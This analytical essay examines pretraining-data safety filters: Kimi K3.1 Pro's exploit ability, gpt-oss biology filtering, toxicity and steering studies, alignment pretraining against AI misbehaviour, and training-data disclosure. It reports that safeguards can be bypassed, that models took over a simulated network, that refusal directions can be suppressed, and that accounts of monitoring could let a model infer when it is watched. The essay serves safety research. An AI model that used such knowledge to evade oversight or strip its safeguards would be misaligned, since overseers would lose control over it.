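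These figures compare K3.1 Pro with other models, so they do not measure how much useful ability it lost to the filter. That would require a comparison with the version trained without the removals, and the published scores for that version cover only exploits. K3.1 Pro could have lost several points in coding to the filter and still have beaten K3 because of its extra training. The published results also include no test of defensive work, such as finding and repairing a flaw in one's own program. That omission matters because Moonshot defends open weights partly on the grounds that they help organisations check old software that nobody reviews.

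Moonshot kept its promise to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that they appeared on Hugging Face on November 4, under a licence that allows modification and redistribution, with extra conditions for large businesses. IT之家 reports that the model immediately ranked first among open-weight models and 13th overall on Agent Arena, an outside evaluation that estimates general ability from more than 17,500 real working sessions.

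Nobody appears to have published an independent version of the exploit comparison, and nobody outside Moonshot could repeat it in full without the unfiltered weights. The safety organisation FAR.AI did test the model's refusals, and found that it complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% once testers bypassed its safeguards (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*). Any protection that remains after a bypass must come from what the model doesn't know or can't do.

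### Does a fall of 9.5 points matter?

Even if the filter did everything Moonshot claims, K3.1 Pro would be a far more capable tool for an attacker than K3, and in that sense its release increased the danger. But attackers could also have used DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, whose weights were also public and which was slightly better at exploits by Moonshot's figures. By that comparison, publishing K3.1 Pro gave attackers little that was new.

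OpenAI reasoned in a similar way when it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, noting that they added little to the biological abilities of existing open-weight models. The argument is sound for any one release, but every developer can use it in turn. If each new model only has to stay near the best public one, small increases can add up to a level of danger that nobody would have accepted in a single release.

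Moonshot instead set its limit relative to closed models, and says K3.1 Pro is behind those that have been public for at least three months. The benchmark table shows K3.1 Pro behind the leading closed models in security. It scored 74.7% on ExploitBench, while three of them scored between 83% and 100%. On ExploitGym, another exploit test, it scored 20.7%, while the same three scored between 30.4% and 42.4%.

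This limit moves, however. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a simulated company network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) cautions that the models' safeguards were off, no human defenders watched the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. Still, the median successful run of the newer Astra model cost only $168. Under Moonshot's rule, an open-weight model could acquire the same ability once closed models had moved further ahead.

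The rule also treats equally capable models as equally dangerous, although OpenAI keeps control of its closed models after release and Moonshot loses control of its weights. A delay of a few months does help, because defenders can use the closed models to find and repair flaws first. It helps least with the neglected old systems that Moonshot mentions, because their owners may not install a repair for years. An absolute limit, such as a level of exploit-writing ability above which the company would not publish weights, would answer these objections. Under such a limit, it would be hard to justify publishing a model that solves 17 of 21 real exploit tasks, whatever it would have scored without the filter.

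### OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss

OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss states that the company filtered the pre-training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o, an earlier model. It doesn't describe the filters or their effect. Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, called companies that make such statements "incredibly secretive" (Goldman, 2025, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*).

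*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that, besides using the filters, OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets to about half. To see whether this made a difference, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model that performs similarly on general tests and whose biology data OpenAI had not cut. They trained o4-mini not to refuse, using the same data as for gpt-oss, so that refusals would not distort the comparison. They expected gpt-oss to do worse in biology, but it did about as well as its general ability would predict. They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

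O'Brien was probably referring to this when he wrote in 2025 that the positive results from EleutherAI and Anthropic were hard to reconcile with "OpenAI's negative results". He gave no link, but he co-authored the later paper by Casper and colleagues that treats the gpt-oss study as a failure of filtering.

The result is less negative than it sounds. A large model can learn most of a subject's facts from half the text, since many documents repeat the same ones. EleutherAI, by contrast, tried to remove nearly every hazardous document. Wallace and colleagues do not state whether o4-mini's data had gone through the GPT-4o filters. If it had, the comparison measures only the effect of the halving, not of the filters. Because o4-mini is a different model, differences in its training could also have hidden a modest effect.

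The comparison does show that gpt-oss kept its useful biology knowledge. Though disappointing for safety, this finding should reassure anyone who feared a less useful model. Wallace and colleagues draw another mildly reassuring inference, that an attacker may gain little by giving gpt-oss more biology text, because having less of it made so little difference.

### Can a filter be precise enough?

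Anthropic's later experience seems to have been closer to OpenAI's than to the results of its own published study. Early in 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, drew attention to an explanation of why Anthropic decided not to rely on filtering against chemical and biological weapons. The explanation came from Jerry Wei, who works on misuse at Anthropic. Wei accepted the basic case for filtering. But when Anthropic removed only information directly about such weapons, the model's abilities in the area fell relatively little, and wider filters had mixed results.

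Wei thought more research might have improved on this, but that an effective filter would probably have to remove a very broad range of biology and chemistry. The model would then be much less useful to scientists, and he was not convinced the added safety was worth it. Another participant added that Anthropic had filtered some weapons-related text from the training data for Claude Opus 4, hoping to keep the model below one of the company's risk thresholds, but still could not rule out that the model had crossed it.

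O'Brien replied that an account without figures should not change anyone's mind much in either direction. He asked how much neighbouring knowledge the model had lost for each reduction in dangerous ability, whether the filter was a simple word list or had several stages, and whether Anthropic had tested the models with textbook questions or with tasks designed by experts. He also asked whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on nearby subjects. He said that in his own team's work, replacing flagged documents with extra general biology had made up for most of the loss in harmless knowledge. He agreed, though, that it would be hard to make crude filters precise.

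O'Brien's questions are fair, and Wei's account leaves them open. But O'Brien's evidence doesn't resolve Wei's main worry, which is about research. EleutherAI's models were too weak at biology to help a virologist even without a filter, so they can't show whether filtering removes that ability. The filtered models did keep their college biology, but that is fairly far from hazardous knowledge, while research on dangerous viruses is very close to it. A filter could easily be precise enough to spare college biology and still remove the knowledge this research needs. To settle the matter, someone would have to filter the training data of a model strong enough to be useful in a laboratory, then have experts test it on both harmless and hazardous research tasks.

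Even if Wei is right about precision, Anthropic's decision is a poor guide for developers of open-weight models. For Anthropic, filtering would have added one more safeguard to several others, while making its models less useful for science. A developer who publishes weights can't rely on those other safeguards, as O'Brien pointed out, so the same loss of useful knowledge improves safety more.

### A public version and a vetted one

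O'Brien suggested that developers could avoid much of this trade-off by making two versions of a model. The developer trains one model on filtered data up to the end of mid-training, then copies it. One copy gets ordinary post-training and goes to the public. The other trains on the removed text and any other sensitive material before post-training, and goes only to registered users, such as biologists. He guessed that more than 99% of users would need only the public version, which might be useful up to the level of a first-year doctoral student.

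He was thinking mainly of closed models, but a developer could publish the weights of the filtered copy and keep the full one on its own servers. It could not safely share the full weights, even with vetted users. If 100 laboratories each had a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%, and a single leak would be enough to defeat the restriction. Vetted users would therefore lose most of what makes an open-weight model attractive, including the freedom to modify it and to keep confidential data on their own machines. That could rule out the full version for a hospital with patient records or a security firm with a client's source code.

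Companies have already begun to vet users in computer security. IT Magazine's *OpenAI verschärft Sicherheitskonzept für eigene KI-Modelle* describes OpenAI's plan for a "trusted access" programme that gives security professionals graded rights for defensive work. How much vetting achieves depends on which models anyone can download. The evaluation firm Vals ran two tests on simulated company networks. An open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on average, compared with 81% for Daybreak, OpenAI's most advanced cyber model, which only trusted partners can use. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* also reports that an attack with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for another OpenAI model. When a public model performs almost as well and costs so little to use, vetting mostly inconveniences honest users.

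The proposal suits biology better than computer security. Relatively few people need detailed knowledge of how dangerous viruses behave. Most of them work for institutions that can vouch for them, and many already go through checks before they may handle the viruses. In computer security, the legitimate users include almost everyone who writes software, and many of the people best at finding flaws work alone, some under pseudonyms. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may need the full model more than a bank does, but has no employer to vouch for the work.

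Even in biology, a developer would have to decide whose credentials to accept. A company in California or Beijing can easily check a professor at a famous university, but will find it harder to check a veterinary laboratory in a poor country, where the dangerous disease may occur. Sanctions or export rules may also forbid the company to serve some countries at all. Students would not qualify for a tool that could help them learn the subject until they had already learned it. Historians and arms-control researchers, who study weapons programmes without working in a laboratory, might not fit any of the categories.

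Vetting would also not help the communities whose writing a filter removes by mistake. A herder may get poor advice about anthrax in cattle because the filter discarded pages about it. The herder has no reason to suspect that a better version of the model exists, and would not qualify for it as a biologist. Only a better filter, or someone who checks what the filter removed and restores the harmless pages, can repair that loss.

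## Filtering knowledge and filtering behaviour

Developers filter out text about weapons to keep a model from learning certain things. They also filter out abusive and otherwise harmful text to make a model behave better. This second practice is older and more common, but it works less well. In some experiments, models trained without harmful text ended up less safe than models trained with it.

### What a model knows and what it tends to do

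A model's knowledge is what it can get right, and its dispositions are what it tends to do when it could act in several ways. A model can have dangerous knowledge without being disposed to share it, like a chatbot that understands dangerous viruses but declines to discuss them. It can also be disposed to help with something dangerous without knowing how, and readily make up wrong instructions for a weapon.

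We can tell whether knowledge or behaviour matters more for a particular harm by asking what a willing person of ordinary education would still have to look up. They could write an insult without looking anything up. Fraud takes very little research, because a fake letter from a bank requires the same skill as a real one, plus perhaps some details of how a payment system checks identity. Extremist persuasion is more mixed, because flattery and appeals to grievance are general skills, but a convincing recruiter also has to know the movement's vocabulary, heroes and texts.

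Exploit code is the hardest case. An attacker needs precise facts about a flaw in a particular program. A filter could remove those facts, but a good programmer can rediscover them by reading the code. That may be why Moonshot's filter reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's skill at exploits so little.

If the distinction is sound, a filter should do almost nothing against insults and fraud, a little against extremist persuasion, and not much against exploits. Researchers have tested this prediction most directly for insults.

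### Training only on safe text

*Safety Pretraining* reports that removing bad text seems to have done harm in one case. The team scored web pages for safety from 0 (harmless) to 5, then trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the data. After ordinary post-training, which included refusals, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. The team then trained them on school mathematics problems, which are harmless but weaken refusals, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

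The model trained on the raw data complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, compared with 43.8% for the model trained only on pages with a score of 0. The team's explanation is that a model that has never seen unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it.

Adding new text worked much better. The rate fell to 33.6% when the team added rewritten versions of the mildly unsafe pages, to 25.1% with dialogues that were based on the worst pages and showed an assistant refusing a request, and to 20.0% with articles explaining why such requests are harmful.

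Finally, the team scattered a warning tag through unsafe text during pre-training. When the model generated an answer, a search program compared several continuations and dropped those most likely to lead to the tag. This reduced compliance to about 8%, compared with about 30% when the team introduced the tag only in post-training. However, someone who downloads the weights can leave out the search program.

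Only the comparison between 38.8% and 43.8% tests removal alone, and the filter crudely dropped every page with even a slight safety concern. When EleutherAI retested models from the study, the filtered ones did not consistently resist hostile fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that removal did not help, but less certain that it did harm.

The added text may also have made the model refuse more harmless requests, although the study's own test found no increase. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* found that the released model refused 33.2% of harmless prompts, about twice the rate of its own models. Different post-training cut this to 17.3%, but the model then complied with more harmful requests.

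*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, varied when the rewritten text and refusals entered pre-training. With ordinary text generation, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe at the end of pre-training. The safest models saw only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of training, with the rewritten text and refusals added after that. The study had no model trained on raw data, so it shows that adding this material is better than only removing unsafe text, but not that removal is worse than leaving the data unfiltered.

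### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of adding abusive text to training data rather than filtering it out. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, on a fixed amount of text from C4 and varying amounts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25%, and the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice to reduce the effect of chance.

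They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic, and steering worked best. In steering, a program finds the direction in the model's internal activity that best separates toxic from harmless text, then pushes the activity away from the toxic side while the model writes. The table shows average toxicity, on a scale of 0 to 100, for 3,000 prompts from the ToxiGen test.

| Treatment after pre-training | C4 only | With 10% from 4chan |
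|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model. After every treatment it was less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment, though only slightly with ordinary fine-tuning. Strong steering damaged it more than the clean model, raising its loss on general text from 2.62 to 3.23. But weak steering was enough to make it less toxic than the strongly steered clean model, with a loss of 2.65 compared with 2.88. Raising the share of 4chan text above 10% made the steered models worse again.

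The results were similar on prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), which had found that further training on selected text made models less toxic when they wrote without a prompt, but that they could still produce toxic text when prompted. The evidence on deliberate attacks is weaker. With strong steering, optimised prompts drew harmful answers from the 4chan model in 38.5% of cases and from the clean model in 46%. With 200 prompts, chance could easily produce that difference.

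For an open-weight model, the first row of the table matters most. Steering happens while the model runs, so anyone with the weights can switch it off, and without it the model that learned from 4chan is the worse one. Preference training changes the weights themselves, but further training can undo it. Li and colleagues show how a developer can improve a model's behaviour when people use it as intended, but they don't aim to protect it against tampering.

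### Why toxic text might make steering easier

The proposed mechanism depends on how a model stores concepts. Researchers often treat a concept as a direction in the space of the model's internal activity. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so these directions cannot all be at right angles. Li and colleagues define a concept's entanglement as the largest overlap between its direction and any other. The overlap is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they lie along the same line. If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8 with some harmless concept, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along the harmless direction.

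The team first tested this in a tiny model that had to fit 12 features into 4 dimensions. The lowest possible average entanglement was √((12 − 4)/(11 × 4)), or about 0.43, and most features had an entanglement of about 0.8. A feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, but the gap shrank as the team added examples of it. By analogy, a model that has seen little toxic text should have a more entangled representation of toxicity, and steering that representation should do more collateral damage.

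In the larger models, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity identified toxic text slightly more accurately when the training data included 4chan. The average gain was only about one percentage point, but classifiers on more of the model's components became very accurate, and steering acts on the best 30 components. Longpre and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data are worse at recognising toxic text, which also fits this account.

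However, a model that recognises harm does not necessarily avoid it. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a study of code-writing models, cites evidence that a model may comply with a request while still representing it as harmful. A distinct internal concept of harm can be used to steer a model away from harmful behaviour, but an attacker can also use it to steer the model towards such behaviour. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports that when the internal direction associated with refusing was suppressed, its own models, which had been trained on harmful text with added comments, lost more of their resistance than the other models did. The paper suggests that a sharper representation of harm may be easier to exploit.

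### When should filtering work?

EleutherAI offers a speculative explanation for why its filter worked when toxicity filters did not. The hypothesis is that a model may need bad examples to learn how to behave, but not to remain ignorant of a fact. Being rude or compliant requires no precise information, so a model can learn it almost anywhere. Scientific and engineering knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, so removing them would leave the model with nothing to learn it from.

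The hypothesis combines precision and rarity, and precision is probably more important. Rathi and Radford filtered out much of a model's medical knowledge even though medical text is common on educational web pages.

Two kinds of result would count against the hypothesis. Filtering out a disposition might give lasting protection, so that restoring the behaviour took about as much retraining as restoring filtered biology knowledge. Or filtering out precise facts might leave a model more dangerous after post-training than an unfiltered model given the same post-training. Researchers would have to decide before the experiment whether their target was knowledge or a disposition. Otherwise they could label every success knowledge and every failure disposition, and no result could refute the hypothesis.

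The existing studies are a poor test because EleutherAI counted correct answers, while *Safety Pretraining* counted compliance. If a model gives a willing but useless answer, the filtering can count as a failure on a compliance test and a success on a knowledge test. The filtered models in *Safety Pretraining* may have known less about how to do harm and still have agreed to help more often. A better experiment would filter out text about a fact and equally rare text about a disposition, and apply both tests to the same models before and after retraining.

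### Text about AI

The web contains many stories and papers about AI that deceives people or seizes power. A model trained on them might learn that AI assistants behave this way, and do the same when it acts as one. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with models of 6.9 billion parameters. O'Brien was on the team, and the unfiltered model started from the one pre-trained for *Deep Ignorance*.

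For the filtered model, the team used word lists to remove general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of other intelligent non-humans. This removed 9.3% of pre-training documents and 7.9% of mid-training documents, which the team replaced by repeating other text. For two further models, the team left the data unfiltered and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices. The AI systems choose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

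Each test question described a scenario and two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what the AI's developers or users intend. Some questions came from articles and others from textbooks. The team created synthetic documents about similar situations only for the questions from articles.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
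|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering alone cut misaligned choices by nearly a third on article questions and by nearly half on textbook questions, which is some evidence against the idea that filtering fails for dispositions. It does not clearly refute that idea, because the team did not try to retrain the filtered model into bad behaviour with hostile data. What the model lost, a set of claims about how AI systems act, may also have been closer to knowledge than to a disposition. Adding good examples worked far better than filtering, and doing both worked about as well as adding examples alone.

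All the models then went through the same post-training, on about 2 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action in 9% of article questions, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model trained with bad examples also ended up better than the unfiltered one, which resembles what Li and colleagues found with 4chan data. The good examples lowered average scores on general tests by 2 to 4 points. They also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly unsafe data makes a model misbehave more widely.

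The large drop on article questions may partly reflect practice, since the documents described similar scenarios. But the textbook questions had no such documents, and the drop there was just as striking. A more serious limitation is that picking one of two described actions is very different from operating a computer for hours. Tice and colleagues say their models were too weak for realistic tests of that kind.

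It is unclear how early the examples must be added. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding them in the last 1% of training before post-training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, which added short moral reflections to ordinary and harmful documents, found that starting late did not improve choices in unfamiliar dilemmas. Starting from the beginning cut risky choices by about 18 percentage points in its 3-billion-parameter model, but by only about 2 in a smaller one. The two studies may disagree because the reflections in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* did not describe the kinds of dilemma it tested, so the model had to generalise further.

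The same study tested whether the effects survived further training of the finished models. Training on 60,000 chemistry examples raised compliance with direct harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. The improvement in the models' choices in dilemmas also shrank, but models that had seen reflections from the start still did better than the others. Mixing 3,000 safety examples into the chemistry data restored the refusals. A company adapting a model in good faith could add such examples, but an attacker would have no reason to include them.

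### What to remove, label, rewrite or add

Removal is best for precise facts that few legitimate users need and that a model can't infer on its own, such as experimental results on making a virus more dangerous. The same reasoning applies to technical instructions in an extremist manual, whatever the developer does with the rest.

Insults and most extremist propaganda should stay in the data, preferably with labels. Removing them does little to stop a model from being abusive, and moderators need models that recognise abuse. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* found that its reflections did little to make small models follow the written principles unless the models also learned from the harmful documents.

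The evidence for labels is mixed. Li and colleagues tested two ways of marking training text with its toxicity and then prompting for harmless text. The two methods cut the ToxiGen score from 41.4 to about 20 but barely changed the score on the other set of prompts. If the model is open-weight, a user could prompt for the toxic label instead. A developer who publishes a model without post-training also has little reason to add extra toxic text, because that would only make the model more toxic.

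Rewriting suits fraud scripts and dangerous advice, where the harm comes from the purpose of the text. A model trained on a fraudulent letter rewritten as a warning still learns how the trick works, which it needs to help a likely victim. Neither rewriting nor deletion will stop a fraudster who has removed the model's refusals, because the model can still write a persuasive letter.

Developers should add examples of AI behaving well and keep most of the existing stories and arguments about dangerous AI. Filtering these out would remove much of the model's knowledge of AI safety. Tice and colleagues suggest a narrow exception for detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because these could help a model infer when it is being monitored.

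None of these treatments does much about exploit code. A developer can remove working exploits for unpatched flaws, but the model would keep the general skill of writing exploits, and good examples affect only whether it uses that skill.

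## The case for documenting training data

Most of the evidence about safety filters comes from research teams that described their filters in detail and trained models to test them. Companies that release large open-weight models usually publish a sentence or two about theirs. Fuller documentation would let outsiders check what a filter does, but it could also help people find the text that the filter removes.

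### Five grades of disclosure

A *general summary* names the broad kinds of data a developer used, such as web pages, licensed books and text written by other models, and roughly how much of each. EU law requires such a summary. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) graded five published summaries. Four passed, including those for Apertus, a Swiss model family, and SmolLM, Hugging Face's family of small models. The summary for Microsoft's Phi failed.

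A *list of sources with proportions* is more exact. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues report that academic PDFs supplied 13.6% of the pre-training tokens, code 6.9%, mathematical web pages 2.6%, arXiv papers 0.9%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks 0.04%. Ordinary web pages make up the remaining 76%.

A *full processing recipe* lists every step from the raw sources to the training text and includes the code. The recipe for Olmo 3's web pages starts with 252.6 billion documents. Simple rules for spam, length, repetition and language remove 84.6% of them, and removing duplicates then leaves 9.7 billion.

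The next grade is *the filter with its threshold and error rates*. Here the developer publishes the word list or classifier, the score at which it removes text, and its measured error rates. Developers already do this for quality filters. For example, Hugging Face released the classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, with its threshold (3 on a scale of 0 to 5) and its F1 score (82%).

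The highest grade is *the corpus itself*, the text on which the model trained.

| Grade | What an outsider can check about a claimed safety filter | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| General summary | That the developer claims to have filtered | Whether the filter removed anything |
| Sources with proportions | Whether the data include likely places for hazards, such as biomedical papers | What the filter did to those sources |
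| Full recipe | Which training stages the filter covers, and whether model-written text passes through it | How often it is wrong |
| Filter, threshold and error rates | Recall and wrong removals on the outsider's own test documents | Whether the developer ran it on the real data |
| Corpus | Which hazardous documents remain and, by comparison with the raw sources, whose harmless text is missing | Whether the model trained on this corpus |

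A developer can narrow the last gap by also publishing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. An outsider can start from one checkpoint, train on the data that supposedly came next, and check whether the result closely matches the following checkpoint. Replaying another developer's data in order is feasible. *Apertus* (2025) did it for a different purpose, to compare training methods. The team ran the data-loading software of OLMo 2, Olmo 3's predecessor, saved the exact sequence of tokens from the first 20,000 steps, and trained its own models on them.

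### The Open Source Initiative's definition

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI on October 28, 2024. The definition requires developers to release the weights, the complete code used to process and filter the data and train the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". That information must cover where all the data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered them, and where others can get the parts that are public or for sale.

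On the grades above, this covers the full recipe and much of the filter, but not the filter's error rates. Whether developers must release the corpus is less clear. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025), the definition does not require developers to provide training data. The Open Source Initiative's own FAQ, in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, is a little stricter. It says developers must share data that anyone may legally copy and pass on, but need only describe data they can't share, such as patient records. The organisation argues that requiring developers to share all their data would make open-source AI impossible in fields like medicine. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) welcomed the definition but called its data-sharing requirements contentious.

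Volunteers who tested the definition found that EleutherAI's Pythia and the Allen Institute's OLMo met it, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not, even though all four have public weights.

The definition has no safety requirement, so a developer can comply without filtering for hazards. But a developer who does filter has to publish the filtering code, so one who keeps a weapons filter secret to avoid helping attackers probably can't call the model open source. The definition covers data used for training, so it doesn't apply to the documents the filter removed.

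"Substantially equivalent" is also a weak standard for checking a filter. Two corpora could produce equally capable models even if one contained a few hundred dangerous papers and the other none. To find those papers, an outsider needs the text or an exact list of documents.

### The argument from verification

The safety case for documentation has three premises:

1. A claim to have filtered is worth little unless someone can check it.
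2. Tests of the finished model cannot show everything it learned.
3. Access to the data makes the missing checks possible.

Developers probably seldom lie outright about filtering, since they have reputations to protect and may face legal trouble for false statements. Their claims still need checking because a true statement may not show how much safer the model is. "We filtered out hazardous biology" is true of a filter that catches 95% of the relevant documents and of one that catches 5%. OpenAI presumably told the truth about filtering the data for gpt-oss, yet its own researchers found that the model did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. Even a claim with a number, like Moonshot's for Kimi K3.1 Pro, remains unchecked when nobody outside the company has the unfiltered version.

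The premise about testing faces a more serious objection, which is that a model's danger lies in what it can do. If experts retrain the model on hazardous papers and still can't get useful help with a weapon, its original training data hardly matters. A clean corpus is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, since the model may infer the missing knowledge from harmless science.

But experts can report only the knowledge they managed to elicit from a model. EleutherAI's filtered models seemed to have more knowledge of biology in one format of the same test than in another. Someone may find a better way to elicit knowledge a year after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the weights. Searching the corpus does not depend on anyone's skill at questioning the model. Finding thousands of papers on the filtered subject still in the data is a good reason to distrust a low test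 score. A search cannot reveal what the model inferred from other data, however, so a developer who has both searched the corpus and tested the model has a much better case than one who has done only one of these.

Outsiders can try to work out from a model's weights alone what data it was trained on, which researchers call membership inference. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) is a benchmark for such methods, built on OLMo 2, whose training data are public. Without public training data, nobody could check whether a method's guesses were right, so the tools for investigating undisclosed data depend on some developers disclosing theirs.

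Sceptics can fairly doubt that many people would use access to the data. At 250 words a minute, reading Olmo 3's pre-training data would take over 30,000 years. Training the larger model again would cost about $2.75 million, at Ettinger and colleagues' estimate of $2 per processor-hour. Reading a random sample doesn't help much, because hazards are so rare. If a reviewer reads *n* random documents and finds no hazard, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. In the earlier invented corpus of 400 million documents, the low-threshold filter missed 20,000 hazards. A reviewer who read 10,000 of the documents it kept and found no hazards could conclude only that fewer than about 120,000 remained.

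One better method than random reading is to have experts search the raw web crawl for hazardous documents by a route independent of the filter, such as following citations from papers they already know. Suppose they find 500, and 460 of these are absent from the published corpus. The estimated recall is then 92%, with a margin of about 2.4 points either way. The true figure is probably lower, because prominent papers are easy for both the experts and the filter to find. Still, this is a usable estimate of recall on real documents, which even the best published study of a hazard filter lacks, and it takes a few weeks of expert work instead of millions of dollars.

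Some checks require training a model, but not at full scale. Ettinger and colleagues published small samples of their data mixes, 150 billion tokens for pre-training and 10 billion for mid-training, so that groups with less computing power could experiment. An outsider could filter a sample, train small models on the filtered and unfiltered versions, and compare the models.

### Other uses of an open corpus

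Researchers who have a model's training data can trace a behaviour to the text the model learned it from. *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, from the Allen Institute (Ai2), describes how Glenn Matlin and a co-author traced Olmo's social reasoning to its training data. Dialogue-heavy writing about relationships had an outsized influence, so a filter for social reasoning that looked for psychology papers might have missed much of the influential text. The same method could show which documents a model learns something hazardous from, including documents no expert would have thought to list.

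An open corpus also lets outsiders check whether it contains test questions, which a model trained on them may answer from memory. Ettinger and colleagues describe how, in reinforcement learning with some open-weight models, rewarding answers at random improved test scores about as much as rewarding correct ones. They attribute this to test material in the models' undisclosed mid-training data. They therefore released a set of reinforcement-learning problems that they had checked against Olmo 3's earlier training data.

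Leaked test questions would make safety filters especially hard to evaluate. If the raw data contain pages that reproduce a biology test, a biology filter will probably remove them. The filtered model then scores lower partly because it never saw the answers, which makes the filter look more effective than it is. Anyone with access to the corpus can check for leaks by searching for the questions.

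The best-known discovery in a public dataset was of links to child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a list of more than 5 billion links to captioned pictures from the German non-profit LAION. Developers had used parts of the dataset to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries that he suspected led to such material, and child-protection organisations confirmed many of them. LAION withdrew the dataset and, in August 2024, released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists kept by such organisations.

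This case is close to a direct test of the verification argument. LAION tried in good faith to filter out illegal images before publication, the filter missed thousands, and an outsider found them because the dataset was public. Companies that scraped the same web for private datasets may well have collected similar images, but no outsider could check. The case also shows a drawback of openness, since LAION distributed links to criminal material for more than a year and could not take back the copies that people had already downloaded.

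Publication also helps people who own the text. Site owners often decide to block AI crawlers only after a crawler has copied their pages, and most datasets apply the rules that were in force on the day of the crawl. *Apertus* describes a stricter practice, in which the team removed text from sites whose robots.txt rules opted out as of January 2025, even where an older crawl had collected it legitimately. The newer *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) links to a public list of every training dataset, with versions and licences. A newspaper that objected in 2024 can check whether those datasets include its articles, whereas with most models it would have to guess or sue to find out.

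### What publication can give away

The simplest danger of full publication is that it releases the documents a good filter removed, which form a ready-made collection of hazardous text. The more precise the filter, the more dangerous these documents are to publish, because a larger share of them is hazardous. In the invented corpus, nearly half of the documents removed at the high threshold were hazardous, compared with one in 1,000 overall.

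Publishing the documents a filter removed would give a person without training in biology some help in telling which texts matter, even if all of them are already on the web. Publishing the classifier would also help, because it ranks text by how closely it resembles known hazards. A word list reveals less, and a threshold or an error rate reveals almost nothing. Publishing the filter also makes it easier for someone to write hazardous pages that a future crawl will collect and the filter will pass.

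Developers can also accidentally publish the documents their safety filter removed. If they release the corpus from both just before and just after the filter, anyone can find those documents by comparing the two versions. Developers can easily avoid this by releasing only the final corpus. In a pipeline like Olmo 3's, the steps other than safety filtering discard about 96% of web documents, so a document's absence from the final corpus is almost no evidence that it is dangerous.

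Another worry is that a public corpus lets other people train without the filter. This matters more if the developer publishes the unfiltered corpus, which includes the hazardous text, cleaned and ready for training. With only the filtered corpus, they would have to find the missing text and put it back. For a developer who already publishes weights, the additional risk is small, because people can instead train the published model on hazardous text, which takes much less compute. EleutherAI retrained its finished models on 300 million tokens of hazardous papers, compared with the 550 billion tokens it used to train each model from scratch.

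The risk could grow as fully documented models become more capable. In September 2026 the Abu Dhabi institute IFM released K2 Horizon, six models of up to 375 billion parameters, with their training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* quotes IFM's founder, Eric Xing, as saying the release should show that openness and competitive performance are "not mutually exclusive". If he is right, a well-funded group could follow the published method, add any text it wanted, and get a strong model that had never been trained to refuse anything. But such a group could probably do most of this without the documentation, and other groups could not afford the computing.

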